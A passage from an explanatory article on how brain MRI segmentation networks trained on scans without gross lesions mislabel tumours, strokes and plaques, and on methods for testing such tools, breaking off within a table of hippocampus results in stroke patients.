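# Brain segmentation networks trained on healthy subjects: reliability on scans with lesions, and the detection of distribution shift

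## Segmentation networks, healthy training data and distribution shift

Brain segmentation assigns every point of a brain scan to a structure, a tissue or a lesion. Researchers use it to measure the size of the hippocampus or the thickness of the cortex, and hospitals use the same measurements to support a diagnosis. Neural networks now do much of this work because they take about a minute, while older software takes hours. Many were trained on scans of people without gross lesions, which are large areas of damaged or abnormal tissue such as a stroke, a tumour or the cavity left by surgery. Hospitals then run these networks on patients who were often scanned because a doctor suspected such damage.

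### What the scanner records

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell, called a voxel, corresponds to a pixel in a photograph, and its number sets its brightness. Research scans commonly have voxels 1 mm on each side, so a brain of 1.2 litres fills about 1.2 million of them. Clinical scans are often coarser. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023) explain in *SynthSeg*, the paper behind the segmentation network of the same name, that physicians prefer a few thick slices because they can inspect them faster. A voxel 5 mm deep may contain both cortex and fluid, in which case its brightness is an average of the two and represents neither.

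A tissue's brightness on an MRI scan depends on the sequence, the programme of radio pulses and magnetic gradients that the scanner runs. On a T1-weighted scan, fatty tissue is bright and watery tissue is dark, so white matter is lighter than grey matter, and the cerebrospinal fluid around and inside the brain is nearly black. Swelling, many tumours and dead tissue after a stroke hold extra water, so they also look darker. T2-weighted scans reverse this and make water bright. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) keeps watery lesions bright but suppresses the signal from cerebrospinal fluid, which makes it useful for seeing multiple sclerosis plaques next to the fluid-filled ventricles. Software that measures anatomy mostly uses T1-weighted scans, on which grey and white matter are easy to tell apart.

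Acquisition contrast is the difference in brightness that the sequence and scanner produce between tissues. Lesion contrast is the difference in brightness between a lesion and the tissue around it. Changing the sequence alters both, but a new lesion can appear without any change in scanner settings.

MRI intensities also have no fixed unit, unlike CT values, which are on a scale anchored on water and air. Two scanners running similar protocols give the same tissue different intensities, according to *Tissue-Based MRI Intensity Standardization*, and multiplying one scan by a constant does not correct the difference, because acquisition settings affect intensity nonlinearly. The usual first step is still a linear rescaling. SynthSeg, for instance, maps the 1st and 99th percentiles of each scan's intensities to 0 and 1. This removes the arbitrary scale but leaves differences in the relative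 brightness of tissues.

### From voxels to labels and volumes

Most segmentation networks descend from the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. In its contracting half, small filters slide over the image and compute weighted sums of neighbouring values, producing "feature maps" that respond to edges, textures and larger patterns. After each round, the network halves the resolution and doubles the number of maps, so the deepest layers hold a coarse description of wide areas. The expanding half restores the resolution in steps, and at each step a skip connection brings in the detailed maps from the matching level of the contracting half. The output therefore draws on both wide context, which helps to tell the hippocampus from the amygdala next to it, and fine detail, which places the border between them.

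The last layer gives every voxel one score, or activation, per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(a_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a_j(x))}$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the activation for label $k$ at voxel $x$, and $K$ is the number of labels. Suppose a voxel scores 4 for grey matter, 2 for white matter and 1 for fluid. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network labels the voxel grey matter. Apart from rounding, the probabilities add up to one whatever the scan contains. If there is no "tumour" label, the network still gives a tumour voxel one of the existing labels, and a probability of 0.84 is only relative to the other labels.

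The rest of the design varies. SynthSeg is a three-dimensional U-Net with five levels of resolution. Henschel, Conjeti and colleagues (2020) built FastSurfer as a fast replacement for an older package. It runs three two-dimensional networks, one for each direction of slicing. Each network receives seven neighbouring slices and labels the middle one, and a weighted average of the three sets of probabilities determines the final label. FastSurfer separates 95 structures in under a minute on a graphics processor.

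Clinical software calculates a structure's volume by multiplying its number of voxels by the volume of one voxel, then compares the result with volumes from healthy people. *Clinical Prediction of Functional Decline in Multiple Sclerosis* describes the commercial tool mdbrain, which contains a U-Net-based network and compares 42 regions with those of 6,371 healthy people aged 10 to 97, adjusting for age, sex and head size. Another product, Quantib ND, marks a volume below the fifth percentile as pathological; researchers tried it on patients with suspected dementia in *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia*. By definition, 5% of healthy people fall below that threshold. The percentile alone also doesn't show whether a hippocampus has shrunk or the network has labelled only part of it.

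### Whose brains, and whose labels

A segmentation network learns from scans paired with reference labels. Tracing by a specialist is the accepted standard, but *Automated hippocampal volume measurement* calls it impractical for routine use even on the hippocampus alone, and a training set needs labels for dozens of structures in many brains. Developers therefore often take their labels from FreeSurfer, a package that combines a statistical atlas of the brain with slow numerical fitting. FreeSurfer took about seven hours per scan in the FastSurfer tests.

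All of FastSurfer's training labels came from FreeSurfer. Its developers chose 140 people for training and 20 for validation, which they used to compare versions of the network. These 160 people came from studies of autism, psychiatric conditions, ageing and dementia. Only 100 were controls; others had diagnoses that included Alzheimer's disease. "Healthy" therefore describes such a training set only loosely, though these cohorts largely lack gross brain damage. OASIS, one of the contributing studies, excluded people with a serious head injury or a history of clinically meaningful stroke but kept people with Alzheimer's dementia, according to the entry rules in *Alteration of the corpus callosum in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*.

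SynthSeg's training set is larger and skewed in the same way. It consists of 1,020 label maps: 20 that experts drew by hand, 500 from young adults in the Human Connectome Project, and 500 from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), whose ageing participants often have marked brain shrinkage and white-matter lesions. The network trains on synthetic images generated from these maps. Billot and colleagues also added white-matter lesions to the maps at random, half of the time. This training covers the small, scattered lesions of old age but prepares the network poorly for a tumour that pushes the midline sideways.

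Scans with heavy lesions can also be excluded from testing. Henschel and colleagues removed five OASIS participants from their test set because extensive white-matter lesions had caused defects in the brain surfaces reconstructed by both FreeSurfer and FastSurfer. This left 649 scans, but the few removed were the most informative about lesions.

Labels made by software have their own errors. A network trained on FreeSurfer's labels tends to average out the random errors, but it reproduces those that FreeSurfer makes in the same place every time, because nothing in training distinguishes them from anatomy. FastSurfer's developers acknowledge this risk and recommend visual checks.

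### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of a segmentation is the Dice score. For a reference region $G$ and a predicted region $P$,

$$\text{Dice}(G,P) = \frac{2\,|G \cap P|}{|G| + |P|}$$

where the bars count voxels and $G \cap P$ is the part that the two share. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Take a hippocampus of 3,000 voxels in the reference and 3,200 in the prediction, with 2,600 in common. Dice is 5,200 / 6,200, or 0.84. The volume, meanwhile, is only 7% too large, because the 600 voxels wrongly added partly offset the 400 missed. A fairly accurate volume can hide a worse segmentation.

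Dice can also be high when a network fails around a lesion. Suppose the white matter of one hemisphere has 200,000 voxels, and the network misses 2,000 of them around a lesion but labels everything else correctly. The score is still 0.995. For studying lesions, the average Dice over a large structure is close to useless unless it is reported with a measurement near the lesion.

The Hausdorff distance between two borders is the largest distance from any point on either border to the nearest point on the other, so zero means a perfect match. Since one stray voxel can determine the result, Billot and colleagues use the 95th percentile instead of the maximum, and Henschel and colleagues use an average computed over whole regions. The choice of measure affects how networks compare. In the FastSurfer comparison, a three-dimensional U-Net scored nearly as well as FastSurfer on Dice for structures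 below the cortex (0.87 against 0.89), but its average Hausdorff distance was more than three times as large.

A network's score also depends on the reference labels it is compared with. Against FreeSurfer's labels, FastSurfer averaged 0.89 on subcortical structures and 0.86 on the cortex. Against manual labels, it averaged 0.80 and 0.81. The two tests used different people, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap, but the first pair of scores measures only how closely FastSurfer matches FreeSurfer. FreeSurfer reaches 0.85 to 0.88 against manual tracing, which is why Billot and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and treat all scores above 0.85 against it as equally good.

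### Kinds of distribution shift

A test score predicts performance in a hospital only if the hospital's scans resemble the test scans. Distribution shift is a difference between the scans a network learned from and the scans it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the causes of distribution shift by whether the change is in the anatomy of the people scanned, the way a scanner turns anatomy into an image, or the way a rater turns the image into labels.

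In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy would yield a different image. For example, a network might learn from scans made on a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then go into clinical use on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. In a population shift, the distribution of anatomy differs between the two groups of people. If the research subjects were mostly old and the clinic's patients are younger, brain size and appearance will differ even on an identical scanner.

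Unseen pathology is the shift that matters most for a network trained on healthy subjects, such as the first patient with a surgical cavity, scanned on the same machine and with the same sequence as the training data. The published schemes for classifying shift do not give it a separate category. Castro and colleagues note that choosing training subjects by visible features, such as lesions, has much the same effect as a population shift. *RadEdit* (2023), a study of stress tests for medical image models, uses a training set of mostly healthy patients as its example of how shift arises. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), groups a new type of patient with blur and protocol changes under "covariate shift".

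Unseen pathology is worth treating separately from other kinds of distribution shift. Castro and colleagues regard population shift as fairly benign in theory, because a relation between image and label that holds in one population should hold in another, but only if the training data cover the variation found in use. Outside that range, nothing guarantees the result. A training set may include at least a few people over 80, but if it excluded tumours, the network has had no examples of them to learn from, even if the hospital's scanners match the research scanners.

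The annotators can change as well as the scans. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of both changes on networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using 53 patients from four centres and seven annotators. The study estimated the fall in Dice when only the images changed, when only the annotation style changed, and when both changed. Because the effect of one change can depend on whether the other has already happened, it averaged over both orders, using Shapley values. When a network trained on one annotator's outlines was tested against another's, annotation accounted for a Dice change of 7.4% on average and image acquisition for 1.6%. When the network moved to a new centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The spread across comparisons was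 wider than any of these averages, so they are unreliable for predicting the effect at a particular hospital. They do show that a lower score at a new site may be partly due to differences in how the reference outlines were drawn.

### An unusual scan and a wrong segmentation

Someone with a new scan and no reference labels has to judge both whether the scan is unlike the training set (out-of-distribution, or OOD) and whether its segmentation is wrong. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out that every scan from a new hospital is technically OOD, though perhaps only some of the segmentations fail, and that segmentations of scans much like the training set can fail too.

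| | Segmentation good enough | Segmentation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Scan like the training set** | A volunteer's 1 mm T1-weighted scan with correct labels | A similar volunteer, with a border error that the network copied from FreeSurfer |
| **OOD scan** | A scan with the face digitally removed, a kind absent from training, with correct labels | A scan with an old stroke cavity, which the network labels as ventricle |

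FastSurfer provides evidence for the lower left cell, where the scan is unusual but the segmentation is usable. Its training set contained no scans with the face removed, yet on 45 such scans from the Human Connectome Project it agreed with FreeSurfer almost as well as on other data, with Dice scores of 0.87 for subcortical structures and 0.85 for the cortex. A detector that flagged the missing faces would have sent 45 largely usable results for review. The upper right cell is a problem for OOD detection because the segmentation fails even though nothing about the scan is unusual. In both cells on the right, the network still produces a complete label map with no error message, which Hong and colleagues call silent failure.

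A lesion does not necessarily make the segmentation fail. A small stroke in the cerebellum makes a scan unusual for a network trained on healthy subjects, but may leave the hippocampal labels correct. Whether the output counts as a failure depends on its purpose. Zenk and colleagues note that there is no universal definition of a faulty segmentation, and they leave the measure of harm to be chosen for each application. A memory clinic that needs only a hippocampal volume could accept a label map that a radiotherapy planner would have to reject.

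## How a lesion misleads a network that has seen only healthy brains

### No label for the damage

A network trained on healthy anatomy has no label for a lesion, so it assigns the damaged voxels one of its existing labels. Training on sharper images or images from more scanners does not change this if the labels stay the same.

The label a lesion gets depends largely on its brightness and position. *Lesion identification using unified segmentation-normalisation models and fuzzy clustering* illustrates this with simulated lesions and SPM5, a statistical package that divides the brain into grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid. SPM5 labelled one old lesion as cerebrospinal fluid and another as intact white matter, although the second was nearly as bright as grey matter. When the researchers added a fourth class for abnormal tissue, SPM5 moved the second lesion into it.

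The two errors matter to different users. Counting a cavity as fluid makes the brain look shrunken, while counting a plaque as white matter leaves the volumes looking normal. A clinic measuring white matter may want the plaque included, since it was white matter before the disease damaged it, but the label map would not show the damage to anyone looking for it.

### When a lesion is as bright as another tissue

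The lesion that SPM5 took for intact white matter lay where white matter is very likely, so its position and its brightness pointed to different labels. A small calculation shows how such a conflict can turn out. Suppose that on a T1-weighted scan grey matter has a mean intensity of 80 and white matter a mean of 110, both with a standard deviation of 10. The lesion lies deep in the white matter, where location alone gives white matter a probability of 95% and grey matter 5%. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence:

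$$P(\text{grey}\mid x) = \frac{0.05\,N(x;80,10^2)}{0.05\,N(x;80,10^2) + 0.95\,N(x;110,10^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the voxel's intensity and $N$ is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance.

| Lesion intensity | How many times better grey matter fits the brightness | Probability of grey matter |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 5% |
| 85 | 20 | 51% |
| 75 | 403 | 96% |

At a brightness of 95, halfway between the two means, brightness favours neither tissue, so the label depends on location. Each further 10 units of darkening multiplies the odds of grey matter by about 20, which is enough to cancel the 19-to-1 advantage that location gave white matter. Beside the cortex, where the two tissues might be equally likely before brightness is considered, the lesion at 85 would have a 95% probability of being grey matter. Plaques of the same brightness can therefore get different labels in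 different places.

Some software computes its labels this way. *A contrast-adaptive method for simultaneous whole-brain and lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Cerri, Puonti and colleagues, 2020) describes SAMSEG, which combines bell curves for the tissues with an atlas that it deforms to fit each brain. A neural network instead uses layers of learned filters that respond to brightness, texture and surroundings together, without explicit tissue means or location probabilities. The Gaussian model illustrates the conflict that a lesion creates, but its percentages do not predict any particular network's output.

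### Adapting to the scanner does not remove the conflict

SAMSEG estimates the mean and variance of each tissue's intensity separately for each scan. If a new scanner doubles all the intensities, or a T2-weighted sequence makes grey matter brighter than white, the estimates change accordingly and the labels can stay correct. Cerri and colleagues still had to add a separate model for lesions. It has its own brightness distribution, a map of where lesions tend to occur, and a small neural network that learned plausible lesion shapes from outlines in 212 people with multiple sclerosis. They also loosely constrained lesion brightness based on that of white matter, because a scan with few or no lesions provides almost no data to estimate it from.

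Re-estimating the means corrects for differences in contrast caused by acquisition, but not for those caused by lesions. If a plaque and a piece of healthy cortex both have an intensity of 80, any rescaling based on intensity alone gives both the same new value. Telling them apart requires position, texture or another sequence such as FLAIR, on which the plaque would usually be much brighter than the cortex.

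If a tool performs well on healthy volunteers from ten different scanners, that is evidence only that it can handle differences in acquisition contrast. However, sequence settings also affect the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding tissue, so a network may mislabel a plaque under one hospital's T1-weighted protocol and label the same plaque correctly under another's.

### How much the tissue volumes change

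Multiple sclerosis researchers were measuring the effect of lesions on tissue volumes before neural networks were widely used for segmentation. *White matter lesion filling improves the accuracy of cortical thickness measurements* explains that plaques that are dark on T1-weighted scans can have intensities near those of grey matter or cerebrospinal fluid, so ordinary classification software may count them as either. *Fully automatic detection of deep white matter T1 hypointense lesions* (2013) describes a lesion detector that uses this error, since a standard classifier gives such plaques a raised probability of being grey matter.

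Researchers can measure the error by segmenting a healthy scan before and after adding artificial lesions, using the volumes from the original scan as the reference. According to *MSRepaint* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), Chard and colleagues (2010) inserted rounded lesions by hand and controlled their total volume, brightness and position. The lesions had between 30% and 90% of the intensity of normal white matter. With 15 cm³ of lesions, the segmentation software SPM5 overestimated grey matter by about 2.3% and underestimated white matter by about 3.6%. In a brain with 650 cm³ of grey matter, 2.3% is 15 cm³, so the error was about as large as if every lesion voxel had been counted as grey matter instead of white matter. People with multiple sclerosis typically lose well under 1% of their grey matter in a year, so an error of this size could hide several years of shrinkage.

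Battaglini and colleagues (2012) made the simulation more realistic by laying the shapes of real plaques over scans of healthy brains. They filled the shapes with random intensities typical of fluid, grey matter or the boundaries between tissues. FAST, another classical program, tended to measure more grey matter as lesion volume rose.

*White matter lesion filling improves the accuracy of cortical thickness measurements* describes the opposite error, linking misclassified lesions to too little measured grey matter and so to an overestimate of its shrinkage. Both errors can occur because classical software estimates the tissue means from the same scan that it is labelling. Suppose that lesions with an intensity of 85 make up 8% of the white matter and the software correctly labels them as white matter. The white matter mean falls from 110 to 108, and the halfway point between the two tissues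 falls from 95 to 94. Voxels between 94 and 95 now count as white matter. Many of these voxels lie along the folded inner border of the cortex, including places far from any lesion, so the measured grey matter volume falls. If the software instead labels the lesions as grey matter, they add to its volume and raise its mean, which raises the halfway point.

Whether the error is positive or negative therefore depends on how bright the lesions are, so subtracting a fixed amount per cubic centimetre of lesion won't correct it. Uhr, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Cortical Morphometry in the presence of white matter lesions*, identify lesions about as bright as the boundary between grey and white matter as particularly troublesome.

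Errors can also pass from one program to the next. In older people with dementia, FAST tends to label dark, diseased white matter as grey matter. *Automatic morphometry in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment* reports that a second program, which used FAST's tissue maps to identify individual structures, could overestimate the volumes of the lateral ventricle, caudate nucleus and insula. A user who saw only the final volumes would have little reason to suspect that mislabelled white matter was the cause.

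### How the disturbance spreads beyond the lesion

A trained network's weights are fixed, so it doesn't re-estimate tissue means. But a lesion can still change its input everywhere, because software usually rescales a scan's intensities before the network receives them. One common method, the z-score, subtracts the brain's mean intensity and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose that a healthy brain has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20. A white matter voxel at 110 then has a z-score of 1.0. Now a very bright lesion with an intensity of 200 takes over 5% of the voxels, as a large tumour might after the injection of a contrast agent. The new mean and standard deviation are

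$$\mu = 0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 200 = 95.5$$

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.95\,(20^2 + 5.5^2) + 0.05 \times 104.5^2} \approx 30.9$$

The healthy voxel still has an intensity of 110, but its z-score is now (110 − 95.5) / 30.9, or about 0.47. Grey matter at 80 happens to stay at −0.50. The gap between the two tissues has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.97, so the network receives a scan with about a third less contrast between them, even in the hemisphere without the tumour.

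Only an extreme lesion has this effect. In a brain of 1.2 litres, 5% is 60 cm³, the volume of a ball nearly 5 cm across. By the same calculation, 15 cm³ of plaques with an intensity of 75 would hardly affect the mean or the standard deviation. Rescaling by percentiles, as SynthSeg does, also gives some protection. A bright lesion that covers 0.5% of the voxels has little influence on the 99th percentile, but one that covers 5% determines it, and the healthy tissue is again squeezed into a narrower range.

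A lesion can also affect distant labels through the network's own layers. The receptive field of an output voxel is the part of the scan that can influence its label. In a U-Net with five levels that applies two filters three voxels wide at each level and halves the resolution between levels, a value at the deepest level depends on 140 voxels along each axis. On a scan with 1 mm voxels, that is 14 cm, about the width of a brain. Nearby voxels usually have the most influence, but the design allows a tumour on the left to affect labels on the right. FastSurfer's networks each receive only seven slices, so their receptive fields are narrower across slices, but they are also wide within a slice.

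In a healthy brain those surroundings help to identify each structure. Himmetoglu, Ciernik and Konukoglu (2025), in *Learning to segment anatomy and lesions from disparately labeled sources*, point out that a model trained only on healthy anatomy will use the lesion area in the same way, as if it were informative. They write the scan as the sum of a healthy part $x_A$ and a lesion part $x_L$. Ideally, the labels of the healthy tissue would not depend on the intensities in $x_L$, so replacing them with random values $\tilde{x}_L$ should make no difference there:

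$$f(x_A + x_L) = f(x_A + \tilde{x}_L)$$

If healthy tissue gets different labels in the two outputs, the contents of the lesion influenced those labels. Himmetoglu and colleagues use this comparison to adapt a network to each patient, but anyone with an outline of the lesion can also use it to detect that influence. They acknowledge that the comparison can miss errors, because the two outputs can agree and both be wrong.

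In *Minimizing the effect of white matter lesions*, Clèrigues and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first analysis of how far the effects of lesions spread in a deep-learning tissue segmenter. They trained a network on the output of a classical program and added artificial white matter lesions to the scans. The lesions caused errors in both, but the network's errors were significantly smaller and stayed closer to the lesions, while the classical program's volumes changed across the brain. They had designed the network to limit such errors. It works on small patches of the scan, which limits its receptive field, and it normalises intensities by percentiles. The result may not carry over to a network that processes the whole brain at once.

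Uhr and colleagues found a similar advantage with tools that researchers already use. They measured cortical thickness in 65 people with multiple sclerosis, before and after replacing the lesions with simulated healthy tissue. The measurements changed less with three tools that segment by deep learning, including FastSurfer, than with the classical packages FreeSurfer and ANTs. A small change shows that the lesions had little influence on the measurement, but the thickness could still be wrong if the tool made the same error on both scans.

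### Displaced and missing anatomy

Those encouraging results concern plaques, which leave the brain's layout mostly intact. Earlier work and first experiments by Himmetoglu and colleagues suggest that multiple sclerosis lesions and the white matter changes of old age have little effect on how a network labels anatomy on T1-weighted scans. The group concludes that this does not hold for tumours.

A tumour and the swelling around it push healthy tissue out of place. A network trained on healthy brains has learned regularities such as the hippocampus lying beside the lower part of the lateral ventricle, but a large mass can compress that ventricle until it disappears from the scan. In the Gaussian example, the 95% probability is now assigned to the wrong place. A U-Net may still label a displaced structure correctly if its neighbours have moved with it, because the network locates structures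 largely from the surrounding image. Errors are more likely where the mass has bent, flattened or separated the structures.

*Modeling and Reversing Brain Lesions Using Diffusion Models* (2025) shows a scan from a public tumour collection on which BrainSuite, a conventional package, mislabelled the right temporal lobe and completely misidentified its pole. The researchers estimated how the brain would have looked without the tumour, ran BrainSuite on that estimate and carried the labels back to the patient's real anatomy. This largely fixed the errors. However, it is a single illustrated case, and the estimate removed both the tumour's abnormal brightness and the displacement, so we can't tell from this example how much each contributed to the errors.

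Tissue loss disrupts the brain's layout in a different way. An old stroke leaves a cavity that fills with cerebrospinal fluid and sometimes opens into a ventricle. The cavity is as bright as the ventricle, so intensity can't distinguish them. The structures between the ventricle and the cortex may be partly gone, but the network still has labels for them. *Automatic brain quantification in children with unilateral cerebral palsy* says that widely used software, including FastSurfer and the commercial tool icobrain, often has difficulty with such large alterations. Its researchers therefore trained separate networks on scans of these children.

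Even multiple sclerosis can cause errors that have little to do with the brightness of plaques. *Reduced accuracy of MRI deep grey matter segmentation in multiple sclerosis* compares four automated methods with manual outlines of the deep grey matter structures. The researchers expected filling the white matter lesions with healthy-looking intensities to improve accuracy, but found no difference. They suspect the errors come from local shrinkage, lesions within the grey matter, diffuse damage in normal-looking tissue, or some combination of these. In *Agreement and longitudinal repeatability of established brain volumetry pipelines*, Šišić, Barakovic and colleagues (2026) also filled the lesions of their multiple sclerosis patients before running six pipelines. The pipelines still agreed less on grey matter, the hippocampus and the thalamus than on white matter, particularly in the patient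 groups. Without reference labels, Šišić and colleagues could not tell which pipeline was wrong, but filling the lesions had evidently not made the patients' brains as easy to measure as healthy ones.

### Confident and plausible errors

Softmax confidence, the highest label probability at a voxel, sometimes falls where the anatomy is abnormal. The lesion with an intensity of 85 had a grey matter probability of 51%, which is a clear sign of conflict. But confidence can also stay high in such regions.

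The two-tissue model shows why. A voxel with an intensity of 40 is four standard deviations below the grey matter mean and seven below the white matter mean. Hardly any healthy voxel of either tissue is that dark, but the formula still returns a probability above 99.999% for grey matter because it only compares how badly the two tissues fit. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three labels give exactly the same probabilities as scores of −96, −98 and −99.

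Unusual input can even raise confidence. If a bright tumour edge produced stronger responses in the filters and tripled the scores of 4, 2 and 1, the leading label's probability would rise from 0.84 to 0.997, with no better evidence for the label. Training doesn't discourage this, because it penalises confident errors only on voxels in the training scans, none of which show tumours. This example doesn't show how often networks are confidently wrong on real lesions.

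The label map may look convincing too. Brudfors (2026) warns of this in *CTseg*, which describes a tool of the same name for segmenting brain CT scans. Like SAMSEG, CTseg is a Gaussian model with a deformable atlas, not a neural network. Its atlas comes from adult brains, including 222 CT scans that three radiologists had all reported as normal, so it cannot represent large tumours, extensive bleeding or surgical cavities. On such scans, Brudfors writes, it can assign voxels to the tissue class nearest in intensity, "producing plausible-looking but structurally incorrect segmentations".

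The warning follows from the model's design, and Brudfors did not measure how often the failure occurs. The validation used 59 people scanned for radiotherapy of the head and neck, with no separate analysis of large brain lesions. Researchers had already used CTseg in 13 published studies with more than 5,000 people, including nearly 3,000 with ischaemic stroke and 403 with bleeding around the brain. Many of those scans may have been close enough to normal for the tool to work. Brudfors advises anyone whose patients differ greatly from the training population to check representative cases before trusting the numbers.

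## Testing a network on scans with lesions

To check a tool on representative patients, as Brudfors advises for CTseg, a hospital needs correct labels to compare with the tool's output. Scans of healthy volunteers often come with an expert's tracing, or at least FreeSurfer's labels. Reliable labels of either kind are usually missing for patients with tumours, because few experts have traced the healthy structures in such brains and FreeSurfer also makes errors near the damage.

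Most public collections of patient scans label only the lesion. BraTS, one of the main collections of gliomas (a common type of brain tumour), outlines the tumour's dead core, the part that brightens with contrast agent, and the swelling around it. *GLI-AL* (2026), which combines labels for anatomy and lesions in glioma scans, points out that the BraTS outlines omit other damage in the same brains, such as white matter lesions. Anyone who treats everything outside the tumour as healthy will count that damage as normal tissue. *FastSurfer-LIT*, a 2025 paper on a lesion-filling tool, reports that no public dataset offered reference labels for the whole brain in patients with such abnormalities. Himmetoglu and colleagues note that even where such labels exist, adding a structure means relabelling every scan.

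Researchers therefore use substitutes, and a good score means something different with each.

### Tracing, correcting and rating by eye

Tracing from scratch is the most direct way to make a reference segmentation, since an expert can recognise a thalamus that a tumour has pushed aside. Correcting a network's draft is quicker, but the expert is likely to move only the borders that look wrong. Smaller errors stay in the reference and inflate the scores of the network that produced the draft and of any other network that makes similar errors.

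Rating segmentations takes even less effort. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Enable Robust Automatic Segmentation of the Rat Hippocampus*, De Feo, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022) had an annotator grade 33,136 slices from rats with and without brain injuries, presenting the scans in random order. The annotator used a scale from 1 (acceptable as it is) to 5 (no resemblance to the structure) and gave a 1 to 88% of the hippocampal regions. In *FastSurfer-LIT*, a rater compared two methods on 100 hospital patients without knowing which was which. Ratings reveal gross failures and can be used to rank tools, but they give only a rough idea of how many voxels are wrong, and a rater may accept a misplaced border if it looks smooth and plausible.

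### Adding lesions to healthy scans

Another approach is to add artificial lesions to healthy scans, as Chard and colleagues did with multiple sclerosis plaques. Comparing the tool's outputs on the altered and original scans isolates the effect of the lesion, but misses any error common to both outputs. Comparing the tool's output with an expert's labels also reveals those shared errors.

Real tumours displace tissue, so pasting a tumour into a healthy scan is not enough. *FastSurfer-LIT* describes a growth model that deforms a healthy scan and its labels together. The model produced 158 cases of artificial glioblastoma, an aggressive glioma.

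Added lesions are particularly useful for measuring errors far from the damage. According to *Lesion Induced Error on Automated Measures of Brain Volume* (2020), some earlier studies of children with head injuries had excluded only the regions where a lesion caused visible errors. This is safe only if the remaining regions are measured accurately, which the researchers tested by inserting lesions into scans of healthy children.

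Simulated lesions are hard to make realistic. The simulated injuries in *FastSurfer parcellation accuracy after lesion filling in moderate-to-severe traumatic brain injury* (2025) had a mean volume of 29 cm³, and only a few exceeded 86 cm³. The researchers suspect that cutting out real lesions and smoothly reinserting them made them milder than the originals. A tool can pass such a test because the lesions were easy to handle, or fail it by reacting to an artificial edge that no patient's scan would contain.

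### Comparing the two hemispheres

When a lesion affects one side of the brain, the other side can serve as a control. Both sides come from the same subject and scan, so the scanner is unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy between them. For example, De Feo and colleagues outlined both hippocampi by hand in rats with an injury on the left. Their network reached a Dice score of 0.921 on the injured side and 0.928 on the other. In a second group of rats, the difference between sides was 0.003 for the network and 0.045 for methods that align a labelled atlas with each scan. The network was trained partly on injured brains, so these results are only weak evidence of how networks trained on healthy subjects would perform.

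Without outlines for both sides, a tester can compare only their volumes. If the hippocampus is smaller on the side of a stroke, the network may have made an error, or the hippocampus may really have shrunk. The comparison also misses any disturbance that affects both sides equally, such as the loss of contrast when a very bright tumour distorts the normalisation of the whole scan.

After some operations, part of the correct segmentation is known without tracing, because the removed structures should not be labelled. In *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation*, Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues (2022) ran their network, LOD-Brain, on scans of five people who had lost an entire hemisphere to surgery. LOD-Brain first locates the structures on a coarse copy of the scan, then refines the labels at full resolution. FreeSurfer often labelled structures that no longer existed, whereas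 LOD-Brain's output looked right. Svanera and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no scores, because their usual reference was FreeSurfer. They could still have counted the voxels wrongly labelled as cortex in the empty half of the skull.

This is encouraging evidence that a network can work despite a drastic change in anatomy, but it comes from only five people. LOD-Brain was also trained on 1,049 scans from 70 datasets that included clinical patients, so a network trained only on healthy people might do worse.

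### Repeat scans

Repeat scans test whether a tool's measurements are consistent. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) used scans of one healthy man from 73 sessions on many scanners over 17 years. FastSurfer measured his left hippocampus at 5.12 cm³ on average and SynthSeg at 4.58 cm³. Each tool's standard deviation was 0.12 cm³, less than 3% of its mean, yet the two means differed by 0.54 cm³. Unless the tools define the hippocampus differently, at least one mean was off by 0.27 cm³ or more.

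Repeatability is necessary, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. A network could mislabel the same stroke cavity as ventricle on every scan and still be perfectly repeatable. Himmetoglu and colleagues compared scans of tumour patients taken four to seven days apart, before and after surgery, but surgery changes the brain. Two scans of a patient with an old, stable lesion would test repeatability better.

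### Six hippocampus tools on 641 stroke patients

Agreement between tools can also be used instead of a reference segmentation, which makes large tests practical. Schell, Foltyn-Dumitru and colleagues (2023) tested six deep-learning tools this way in *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients*. None of the tools was designed for stroke. e2dhipseg, HippMapp3r and Hippodeep label only the hippocampus, while FastSurfer, QuickNAT and AssemblyNet label the whole brain.

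The scans came from ATLAS 2.0, a public collection of T1-weighted scans with hand-drawn outlines of old strokes. Schell and colleagues started with 655 patients from 33 cohorts. They excluded three for movement, seven for poor resolution and four because the stroke reached the hippocampus. The median stroke in the remaining 641 was 3.7 cm³, and a quarter of the strokes were larger than about 26 cm³. Because of the last exclusion, the study measures only how strokes outside the hippocampus affect its labelling.

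Schell and colleagues built the reference with STAPLE, an algorithm that combines the six outputs in repeated rounds. In each round it estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to the hippocampus, giving more weight to the more reliable tools. It then re-estimates each tool's reliability from how well its output matches this consensus. The researchers kept voxels with a final probability above 0.999 and checked the results by eye.

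| Tool | Hippocampi with no result | Volume similarity | Dice | 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2dhipseg | 8 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 3.83 |
| HippMapp3r | 45 | 0.816 | 0.786 | 6.34 |
| Hippodeep | 0 | 0.953 | 0.909 | 2.69 |
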